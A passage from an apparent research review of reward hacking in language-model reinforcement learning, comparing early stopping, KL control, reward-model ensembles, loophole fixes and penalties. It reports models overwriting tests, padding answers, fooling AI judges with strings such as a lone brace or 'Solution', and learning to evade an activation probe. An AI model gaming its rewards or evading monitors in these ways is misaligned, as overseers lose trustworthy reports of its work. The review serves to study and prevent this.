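The models seem to have returned to cheating because honest reward was scarce. When the researchers limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, the second phase became shorter, and shorter still as they lowered the limit. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, although Llama-3.2-3B still did. This weakens the case for early stopping, because it suggests that exploits take over soonest on hard problems, where the policy has the most left to learn.

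Stopping early sacrifices less if the policy learns quickly before the exploit spreads. In the LeetCode runs of Wong and colleagues, the policy solved about 35% of problems on average when the exploit broke out, compared with 20% before training. A checkpoint from just before the outbreak would preserve that improvement. Adding easier problems postponed the outbreak by about 70 steps on average, which gives the policy more time to learn to solve problems without the exploit. In the mathematics experiment of Deng and colleagues, ordinary training peaked only slightly below the best run with trusted directions, so stopping at that peak would have lost little.

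An operator can also limit how long one reward is used instead of shortening the whole run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used a preference-based reward only in a short final stage of training.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Once the exploit is common, the simplest response is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this helps only if the operator goes back far enough or changes something else as well. The exploit may already be growing in a checkpoint that looks clean. In the earlier example of an exploit that grows from 0.1% to 50% of responses in about 100 steps, only 6% of responses use it at step 60. If training resumes from there with the same settings, it reaches 50% in just 39 more steps.

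Wong and colleagues did both. They took responses from three runs in which the exploit had taken over and used them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Then they repeated the three runs from step 0 with the same seeds and the probe in place, and the exploit did not break out in any of them. The probe also suppressed the exploit in runs with seven new seeds, but there the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, which suggests that the policy was learning to evade it. The probe, rather than the restart, prevented the exploit, and the researchers doubt that repeating training this way would be practical for most production runs.

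None of these experiments turns on one of the five standard remedies after the exploit has taken over. *From Rebound to Remedy* compares remedies over whole 200-step runs, but its three phases show how a mid-run change could mislead an operator. An operator who noticed the early attempts at cheating and raised the KL penalty at step 10 would have seen the attempts decline over the next 15 steps, but they declined in the untreated runs too.

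### Adjusting the KL penalty during the run

Adaptive KL control changes the penalty weight β automatically. Ziegler and colleagues introduced it because runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. The operator chooses a target divergence, and the software then repeats two calculations:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

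new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

β rises when the divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. Clipping limits each adjustment to 2%, so β needs at least 35 adjustments to double and 116 to increase tenfold. That is fast enough for the runs of Ziegler and colleagues, which had about 2,000 to 4,000 batches, but it would be slow in a typical GRPO experiment. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.3, roughly the weight that might offset the gain from an exploit under GRPO, would take 288 adjustments, more than one for every step of a 200-step run.

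If reward hacking follows Gao and colleagues' curve, a controller with the right divergence target could hold the policy near the peak indefinitely. The exact stopping time would then not matter, but the operator would still have to know where the peak is. A divergence target offers less protection against an exploit that works on every problem. Such an exploit may need only 6.9 nats to take over, which is below even the fairly strict target of 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used in one experiment.

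A controller can also react too late and then too strongly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive KL penalty (initial β of 0.05) in which the proxy reward began to fall partway through. The policy had moved so far from the starting model that the penalty came to dominate the reward. Because only the proxy reward was falling, the policy could have been giving up exploits, losing real skill, or both.

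### Why GRPO has trouble recovering

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response uses the exploit. If 99% of responses use the exploit, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 (0.99¹⁶ = 0.85). At 90%, it happens in only 19%, so if an operator acts a little earlier, the policy can learn from many more groups.

Training on the remaining groups doesn't make the policy honest either. If a group has 15 exploits and one correct solution, all 16 responses earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. Training on a group with a failed honest attempt makes such attempts even rarer.

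Lowering the learning rate at this stage would slow any recovery, and clipping can't create a difference between rewards that are already equal. A KL penalty still applies when the advantages are zero. This suggests that a strong enough penalty toward the original model would gradually bring honest attempts back, though no experiment described here has shown this. On problems the model can't solve, those attempts would fail, the rewards within a group would differ again, and the policy could relearn the exploit. The run might then settle at a mixture of the two behaviors or swing between them. A weak penalty does not seem to start this process within a normal run. The runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* had a KL penalty with β = 0.001 throughout, and Phi-4-mini still ended up cheating almost every time.

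### Changing the reward after onset

Changing the reward can remove the model's incentive to relearn the exploit. *IR³* (2026) proposes this as a repair for models that have already learned to hack. It first estimates which part of the reward reflects real quality and which part comes from exploited features. The operator then trains the model further, either on the clean part alone or on the original reward with the exploited part subtracted. In a third version, the penalty's weight rises while estimated hacking exceeds a ceiling and falls once it drops below. This resembles adaptive KL control, but the weight depends on estimated hacking rather than on the policy's distance from its starting point. A fourth version avoids further PPO by training the model on a selection of its own clean responses. All four versions require the exploited features to have been identified correctly, which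 a KL penalty does not.

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model on a schedule, 19 times during the run, using new human comparisons of the current policy's texts. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with a fixed reward model. The fixed-reward policy's summaries were often inaccurate. For the simpler task of continuing stories in a given style, the two methods did about equally well.

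## Do reward-model ensembles remove the errors that a single model has?

An ensemble can correct an error that one reward model makes and the others don't, but not an error that all of them make. Ensembles have reduced reward hacking in several experiments but have rarely stopped it, because training pushes the policy toward responses that every member overrates.

### Combining the scores

An operator with several reward models needs a rule for turning their scores into one reward. The usual choices are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. This last rule lowers the reward when the models disagree. For k scores r₁ to r_k with mean r̄, it gives

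r̄ − √((1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²)

The table applies each rule to two exploits, with invented scores from five models.

| Rule | One model fooled (3, −1, −1, −1, −1) | All five fooled (3, 2.5, 3, 2.8, 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Median | −1 | 2.8 |
| Minimum | −1 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1.8 | 2.6 |

Suppose an honest but mediocre response gets −0.5 from every model. When only one model overrates the exploit, the mean still ranks the exploit above the honest response, while the other three rules rank it below. When all five models overrate it, the exploit beats even a good response that every model scores at 1, under all four rules. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the exploit's score by only 0.2 points because the models' scores are close together.

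Conservative ways of combining scores can penalize a good response when one model wrongly scores it low. If four models score a good but unusual response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −2, the median is 2, but the minimum is −2 and the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.4. A policy trained on either of the two lower scores would learn to avoid that response.

All the rules except the mean also need scores with a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. If one model scored every response to a prompt 5 points higher than the others did, an ensemble that takes the minimum would almost always ignore that model. *Helping or Herding?* solves this with a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

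### Large gains in a synthetic test

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the strongest results in favor of ensembles, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five proxy reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, on the same labels. The five differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order in which they saw the data.

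With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward did not fall when the ensembles used the minimum score or a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, but it did fall when they used the mean and the labels were noisy.

In PPO, a harder test, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking without a KL penalty but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, they eliminated it, and gold reward stayed stable even over 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate reward hacking, which removed much of the gain. After 3,000 steps with noisy labels, the policy trained with the variance rule beat policies trained on single models 63% of the time.

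Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance rule. This supports the idea that training on the mean leads a policy toward responses that some models overrate, and that penalizing disagreement discourages this.

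An operator can't easily get the same benefit by picking the best single model. The reward model with the highest loss on held-out data was not exploited in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses were.

However, the set-up probably favors ensembles. Labels reversed at random don't favor any particular feature, so they are unlikely to lead the five models to the same mistake. Human raters may consistently prefer longer answers or lists, and every model trained on their choices can learn that preference.

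### Different pretraining seeds

*Helping or Herding?*, by a team at Google, tested ensembles on real human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. The researchers pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

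This design made it possible to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different one.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but they differed when the researchers selected responses for high scores. In one test, a 3B model chose the best of 64 summaries and gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the apparent overestimate. Pretraining shapes the features that a reward model uses, and fine-tuning with a new seed leaves most of them unchanged.

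The next table shows the results of training policies on Reddit summaries with PPO, as scored by a larger T5 model that was not used in training. In each cell, the left number is for a KL weight of 0.03 and the right number is for 0.01. Both ensembles use the mean.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | −0.46 / −1.78 | −0.46 / −1.31 | −0.34 / −0.82 |
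| 770M | 1.51 / 1.43 | 1.66 / 1.56 | 1.85 / 2.04 |
| 3B | 1.59 / 1.73 | 2.09 / 2.36 | 2.00 / 2.37 |

If the score falls when the penalty is lighter, the policy has gone past its peak in true reward. At 770M parameters, this happened with the single models and the fine-tuning ensemble, but not with the pretraining ensemble. At 220M, it happened with all three, and the single-model policy scored far below policies that a penalty weight of 0.5 kept close to their starting point, which scored roughly −0.97. At 3B, the two ensembles performed about equally well, and both did much better than a single model.

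In the dialogue task, the pretraining ensemble of 220M models also failed to keep the score from falling. Halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered it from 1.75 to 1.22 with the ensemble and from 1.03 to −0.35 with single models.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. When the researchers used 3B reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, single models had a win rate of 85.3%. Averaging the scores of several models raised it to 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 90.0% for pretraining ensembles. The median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation all did slightly worse than the mean. Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for cautious rules, but they used noisier labels and much smaller reward models.

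These scores may still be too favorable, because the T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking in the same policies.

### Exploits that every member rewards

The researchers then looked for exploits that had survived in the pretraining ensembles. They found five:

- In dialogue, about half of the policy's answers took the form of a list, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data.
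- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for agreement with their source became very short.
- They also left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict anything.

People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. The data showed no preference about lists. The paper suggests that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from their training data. A policy that moves far enough from that data reaches responses where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

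When the policy was trained to write summaries that agree with their source, both kinds of ensemble brought only small gains. Short, vague summaries easily earned high reward from every model in the ensemble, so the policy learned to write them.

### How independent are several models?

Few operators can pretrain five reward models from scratch. They can more easily combine models from different developers, but those models also make many of the same mistakes.

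If k models have errors of the same variance and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the mean's error is a fraction

1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k

of a single model's. For five independent models this is 20%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 60%, and no number of additional models can bring it below 50%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared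 with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Kohli did not train a policy against the panel. In training, the 51 shared errors would have an effect out of proportion to their number, because a policy that finds such errors can exploit them repeatedly.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement between models can't reveal errors that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response really were 2 points better and every model were right. No calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases, so the operator needs some outside information about quality.

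The same study found some evidence in favor of ensembles. Five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. On average, the five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No more elaborate way of combining their scores was clearly better than taking the mean. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so most problems had no correct answer to choose.

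*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more favorable theorem, that if the proxy is close to the gold reward on the starting model's responses, gains on the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It also derives how quickly an ensemble's average gets close to the gold reward, but averaging can achieve this only to the extent that the members' errors cancel.

### Training against several AI judges

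In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems against several AI evaluators at once. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes."

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90% when the policy served as its own evaluator. When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to state that its conclusion was the only logical one.

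The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

This result is more striking because averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it only 1%, the average equals the reward for a probability of about 31%. A single very low score could therefore have greatly reduced the reward for the exploit. But the policy produced arguments that most of the evaluators scored highly.

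Outside information worked better than extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof. An operator can use the method only where some reliable answers exist.

A vote can also preserve an error that makes the policy too cautious. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." A correct answer was supposed to earn 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. The AI judges that scored the answers, when set to be strict, tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the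 12 such answers in training. The resulting policies refused to name 85% and 95% of these capitals that they had known.

Judges don't all have the same flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested whether seven judges would accept strings that contain no answer as correct answers to mathematics problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace 63% of the time, while another, xVerify, accepted no string more than 0.4% of the time. Requiring every judge to accept an answer would have blocked nearly all these exploits, but using xVerify alone would have done so too.

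Blocking some exploits may lead the policy to others. In four runs of that study, the researchers rejected one of the strings by rule, and the policy exploited a different one each time. A policy facing an ensemble could likewise settle on a string that all the members accept. Such strings are not rare, since *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that openers such as "Solution" fool many strong judges from different model families.

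### Training a more cautious policy first

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) asked whether cautious training protects a policy that is later trained against an ensemble. They first trained Qwen3-14B on preference data with DPO, using a penalty weight β of 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38 to keep it close to the reference model. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, with the mean score of three 1.7B reward models as the reward.

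The researchers measured damage by how far the proxy reward rose above the true reward, relative to their starting values, and summed this over the run. The damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the highest figure for the most cautious starting policy. The three reward models also disagreed slightly more about that policy's responses, and training on the mean of their scores does not penalize disagreement.

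This is weak evidence about ensembles, because the study has no run with a single reward model. It is also weak evidence for the paradox. The study tested only three values of β, and the weight of the KL penalty in the later training also depended on β, so earlier caution was not the only difference between runs. The gap between proxy and true reward was mostly negative and once reached about −3 million, which suggests that dividing by a starting value near zero distorted the measure.

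The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a higher β makes the policy's responses less varied, but the proof in their appendix implies the opposite, and the variety they measured was almost the same for all three policies.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. Several methods reduce these requirements, usually by making the models more alike.

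Weight averaging, known as WARM, fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. But the averaged model gives only one score, so the operator can no longer detect or penalize disagreement between the reward models. In Fu and colleagues' PPO comparison, WARM's early success did not last.

Ensemble members can also share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small scoring layers on one 1.3B model. Over three seeds, gold reward fell less than it did with a single scorer. Low-rank ensembles use LoRA to give each member its own small set of changes throughout a shared network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found that these resist reward hacking better than separate scoring layers do. Low-rank ensembles need little storage, but each member normally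 has to process the response separately.

All these methods start from one pretrained model, so they give up the source of variety that helped most in the Google experiments.

### Adding an ensemble during a run

No experiment described here switches from one reward model to an ensemble midway through a run while keeping everything else the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small policy in four rounds, usually with eight seeds. In each round, a gold reward model labeled new responses from the latest policy, and they trained a new proxy on those labels. They then used the newest proxy alone, combined it with the earlier ones by mean or minimum, or averaged the proxies' weights.

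With proxy reward models of 70 million parameters, using the ensemble's mean reward worked no better than using the newest proxy alone. Ensembles did considerably better with proxies of 160 million parameters, whether they used the mean or the minimum reward. By the fourth round, these larger ensembles came close to the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the preference data collected so far.

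When an ensemble averages its scores, older models can outweigh a corrected new one. Suppose three old models score an exploit at 3, a new model scores it at −1, and all four score an honest response at 1. The exploit ranks above the honest response by mean score (2 against 1) but below it by minimum score (−1 against 1). An operator who adds a corrected model during a run should therefore use the minimum or drop the old models.

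New reward models did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy worked much better. They attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety, since a policy that produces only a few kinds of response rarely samples a better one.

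### When the reward is one automatic check

An ensemble made of copies of the same automatic check is useless. If a response overwrites the LeetCode tests, all five copies give it 3.5 points, and the standard deviation of their scores is zero. The operator needs a different kind of evaluator, and the rule for combining its score with the check's matters a great deal.

Suppose a second set of tests, which the policy cannot overwrite, also gives 3.5 points for a correct solution and 0.5 for a failed one. An exploit gets 3.5 from the original check and 0.5 from the second, so its mean score is 2, still more than the 0.5 that an honest failure earns. On a problem the model cannot solve, GRPO gives one exploit among 15 failures an advantage of +3.87 despite the smaller lead, the same as with the faulty original check alone. Taking the minimum of the two scores gives the exploit 0.5 points and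 removes its advantage, but an operator who has such tests could use them instead of the original check.

Where no second set of tests exists, an AI judge can look for signs of cheating. Wong and colleagues told judges how the evaluation works, without revealing the loophole, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how far a response manipulates it. They set each judge's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of honest responses. Such a judge is less likely than another copy of the check to share the check's flaw, but it has its own flaws, and a policy can learn to satisfy both the judge and the check.

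## What removed the exploit in comparable experiments?

Several interventions that change what training rewards or what the model trains on have removed exploits in environments where a light KL penalty did not, so they provide a benchmark for the standard remedies. Most of them also require more from the operator than the standard remedies do.

### Closing the loophole

Wong and colleagues trained the same model on the same LeetCode problems without the loophole. In the 2025 version of the experiment, these policies exploited the loophole about 0% of the time, even when the researchers reopened it for the final test. Policies trained with the loophole exploited it 79% of the time.

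Repairing the reward in the biography task only required counting detail once instead of twice. With this change, the correctness score rose from 0.23 to 0.49 during training instead of falling, and the detail score still rose from 0.30 to 0.37. The scores after training are averages over ten seeds.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared an exact check with several faulty ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can work out exactly which ones decided each case. An explanation gets a high true score if it cites the deciding features and no others.

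One faulty check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing every feature always passed. If three features decided a case, an explanation that cited those three and five others received the full score, but its true score was only about 0.55. The table shows the results after 150 training steps.

| What the training check rewarded | Score from that check | True score |
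|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.731 |
| Citing the deciding features and no others (exact check) | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the deciding features, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The policies trained on the second and third checks learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. With the last check, nearly every response stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

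One faulty check did no harm, although it could not tell certain similar features apart. It usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the true scores in two runs were still 0.844 and 0.806 as a result. The most urgent faults to repair are those that reward something the policy can easily do more of, such as adding citations. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, software and settings. The check for "enough features" lowered the true score in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the loss varied.

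*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a task where a model has to infer a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the correct label for each train. Training on a check that tested only the labels, and so accepted these lists, produced the shortcut. Training on a stricter check eliminated it. The stricter check also required the answer to work on a restated task with the same logical structure.

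An operator can look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the check, which means running it on many deliberately bad responses to see which ones pass. This can reveal, for example, a check that treats printed output as proof that the code works. Such faults are common even in established tests. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, in which 28.5% of tasks accepted an incorrect solution.

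### Penalizing exploits or dropping them

In the 2025 benchmark that Wong describes in *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, the researchers left the loophole open and changed how training treated the responses that used it. They ran the real tests alongside the faulty check to identify every response that passed its own tests but failed the real ones. In some runs they subtracted 3 points from the reward for each of these responses, as much as a correct solution earns for passing, and in others they dropped the responses from the update. They ran each condition for 200 steps with three seeds.

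With the penalty, the final hacking rate was about 0%, the same as before training. With dropping, it was 0.9%, and exploits slowly became more common during training. Both sets of policies solved more test problems than policies trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and had no firm explanation.

A group of 16 responses under GRPO shows why the penalty worked better. Suppose that three are correct, one overwrites the tests and twelve compile but fail. Their advantages are:

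| Response | No intervention | Penalty of 3 points | Dropping the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.73 | +2.08 | +2.00 |
| Exploit | +1.73 | −0.48 | No update |
| Failed solution | −0.58 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

The penalty changes which behavior earns more reward, so training actively discourages the exploit. Dropping responses only withholds reinforcement, and nothing reduces the habit of overwriting tests in the responses that remain. This is how the exploit still took over in four of the ten 400-step runs by Wong and colleagues. The problem could easily have failed to appear in three shorter runs.

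The size of the penalty matters too. On a problem the model cannot solve, a penalty of 3 leaves the exploit with 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, so every advantage is zero. That is enough to keep a rare exploit from spreading, but not to reverse a common one. If 14 of 16 responses overwrite the tests and two fail honestly, a penalty of 4 would give each exploit an advantage of −0.38 and each honest failure +2.65. Without a penalty, the advantages would be the same size but with opposite signs. The benchmark applied its penalties from the start, so it did not test whether they can reverse an exploit that is already common.

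Detection doesn't have to be perfect if its errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that mislabels 10% of responses at random. An exploit then earns 0.8 points on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5), while an honest attempt averages about 1.25 when the model solves 35% of problems. But on a problem the model cannot solve, an honest attempt earns only about 0.2, so the exploit still earns more. In the 2025 benchmark, the model adopted the exploit in one of three runs with a 90% accurate monitor.

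Realistic monitors were much less effective, and most runs whose penalty relied on an ordinary activation probe or AI judge still ended in reward hacking.

The 2025 benchmark also included inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt instead of the reward. Researchers add an instruction during training that says exploiting the tests is acceptable, then remove it for the final evaluation. They hope the model will link the exploit to the instruction and behave honestly without it. In some runs the model ended up hacking little, but in others it learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

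### Easier training problems

Changing the training problems can reduce reward hacking even if no one has identified an exploit. Wong and colleagues built three sets of 992 LeetCode problems. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They gave every trained model the same final test.

The exploit took over in all ten runs on the hard set but in six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time. But runs with probe and judge penalties showed the same trend, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Policies that hacked also kept more of their coding ability when trained on the easy set, solving about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

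GRPO's formula suggests a reason. An exploit among 15 failures gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of the other 15 responses are correct, the exploit's advantage drops to +0.88, and each correct response gets the same advantage. Training then strongly reinforces solving problems honestly.

The exploit also tended to appear later on the easy set. The four clean runs still showed no exploit after all ten easy runs were extended from 400 to 800 steps, which suggests that they were not just slower to develop it.

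This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an intervention prevented an exploit in some runs instead of delaying it. That evidence would be weaker if the falling learning rate kept the policy from changing much in the extra steps. Because of the cost, the researchers did not extend the runs in the other conditions.

Easier problems do not help with every model or task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, they kept Phi-4-mini honest but not Llama-3.2-3B. In the biography task, the researchers used a probe to choose which responses to drop from training, and this filtering was slightly less effective with easier subjects.

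### Refreshing the reward model

Since a reward model has no single loophole to close, an operator can collect new preference labels on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data includes the responses it has been overrating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers showed the value of such updates as early as 2017.

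Wolf and colleagues ran an experiment with four rounds, each using new labels for pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of policy training. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model had negative gold scores. When each round restarted from the original policy, gold scores stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence.

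Training the proxy on all the labels collected so far worked best, partly because it provided more data. But a proxy trained on only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, though it had no more labels than the first proxy, so fresh labels helped even without more data.

Reward hacking shrank, with most of the gains in the first three rounds, but a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the proxy and the gold model, which can reveal errors that don't show up in averages. In every round, the two sets of scores diverged again as the policy moved far from the starting model.

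Continuing from a policy that had already gone wrong did not work, so the researchers also tried starting each round with weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved results steadily on average, but it did not rescue the policies that had deteriorated most.

Another difficulty with restarting, according to the survey, is that a reward model updated alongside one policy may not suit a completely new one. Keeping the old labels should help, because they cover responses that a restarted policy will produce again.

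Another option is to retrain the reward model on existing labels, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports that this produced significantly better policies than standard methods on summarization and chatbot tasks, without new labels or samples. But reweighting cannot supply information that the old comparisons lack, so it should help least with an exploit that none of them contains.

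### What each option demands

| Intervention | Knowledge of the exploit | Labels | Extra computation | Starting point in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the loophole | The fault in the check | None | Little | Original model |
| Penalizing or dropping exact matches | A reliable test for the exploit | One per response, from a program | A second check of each response | Original model |
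| Easier problems | None | None | Sampling to measure difficulty | Original model |
| Refreshing the reward model | None | New comparisons each round | New reward model and policy training each round | Original model each round worked best |

The exact penalty is more useful as a benchmark than as a practical remedy because it relied on the real tests, which could themselves serve as the reward. Where checking correctness takes a lot of resources, Moya and colleagues propose auditing only some of the responses and using the results to correct the update. They prove that, under certain conditions, this reduces exploits and increases correct responses. It did both in their experiments, but these used simple one-step decision problems.

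*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a penalty that needs no examples of the exploit. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They used 60 of the pairs to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked this difference, then reduced the credit given during GRPO to responses that scored unusually high along it. The score separated exploits from other responses well, at 97 on a scale where 50 is chance. The penalty suppressed the exploit more reliably than removing the same direction from the activations while the policy generated its responses.

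Prompt KL regularization and gradient regularization also need no labels or knowledge of the exploit, but the length-free reward model requires the operator to know that padding is the problem.

Using easier problems takes little compute if the operator has them. Sampling 16 responses to each of 992 problems generates about as many responses as 62 training steps. Refreshing a reward model takes much more compute, as well as new labels. Four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' study required 4,000 labeled comparisons and 24,000 policy-training steps. The best version retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, so one pass over the data in each of the four rounds added up to 10,000 comparisons, ten times as many as in a single round.

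Testing these interventions is also expensive. Ten runs of the 2026 LeetCode experiment take 80 to 120 hours on an H200 GPU. Wong lists $7,909 in costs for the 2025 benchmark, including $7,025 for GPU rental and $884 for AI judges.

If the loophole is closed late in a run, the run may still need a restart. The exploit then earns the same 0.5 points as an honest failure, so a group in which all 16 responses still use it provides no learning signal. A single correct solution in such a group would get an advantage of +3.87, but the policy has to produce one first.

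## What do the developers of large models report, and how strong is that evidence?

OpenAI has described in detail two cases of reward hacking in its own models. It removed the reward responsible in one case and withdrew the model in the other. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a run, which is a form of early stopping. Several developers train without a KL penalty, mostly for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. These reports cover real training runs, some on models far larger than those in the controlled experiments, but few include a comparison run.

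### A reward for goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch in November 2025, and rose further with GPT-5.4. Conversations in which the user had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other conversations.

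To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this, since each comparison was within one task. But outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness, so some of the extra score may have been deserved.

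The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI applied the reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instruction, but mentions in samples without it grew by nearly the same proportion. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, by contrast, cheating nearly disappeared when they removed an encouraging sentence from the prompt. The metaphor habit may have carried over more easily than test tampering because a metaphor fits into almost any answer.

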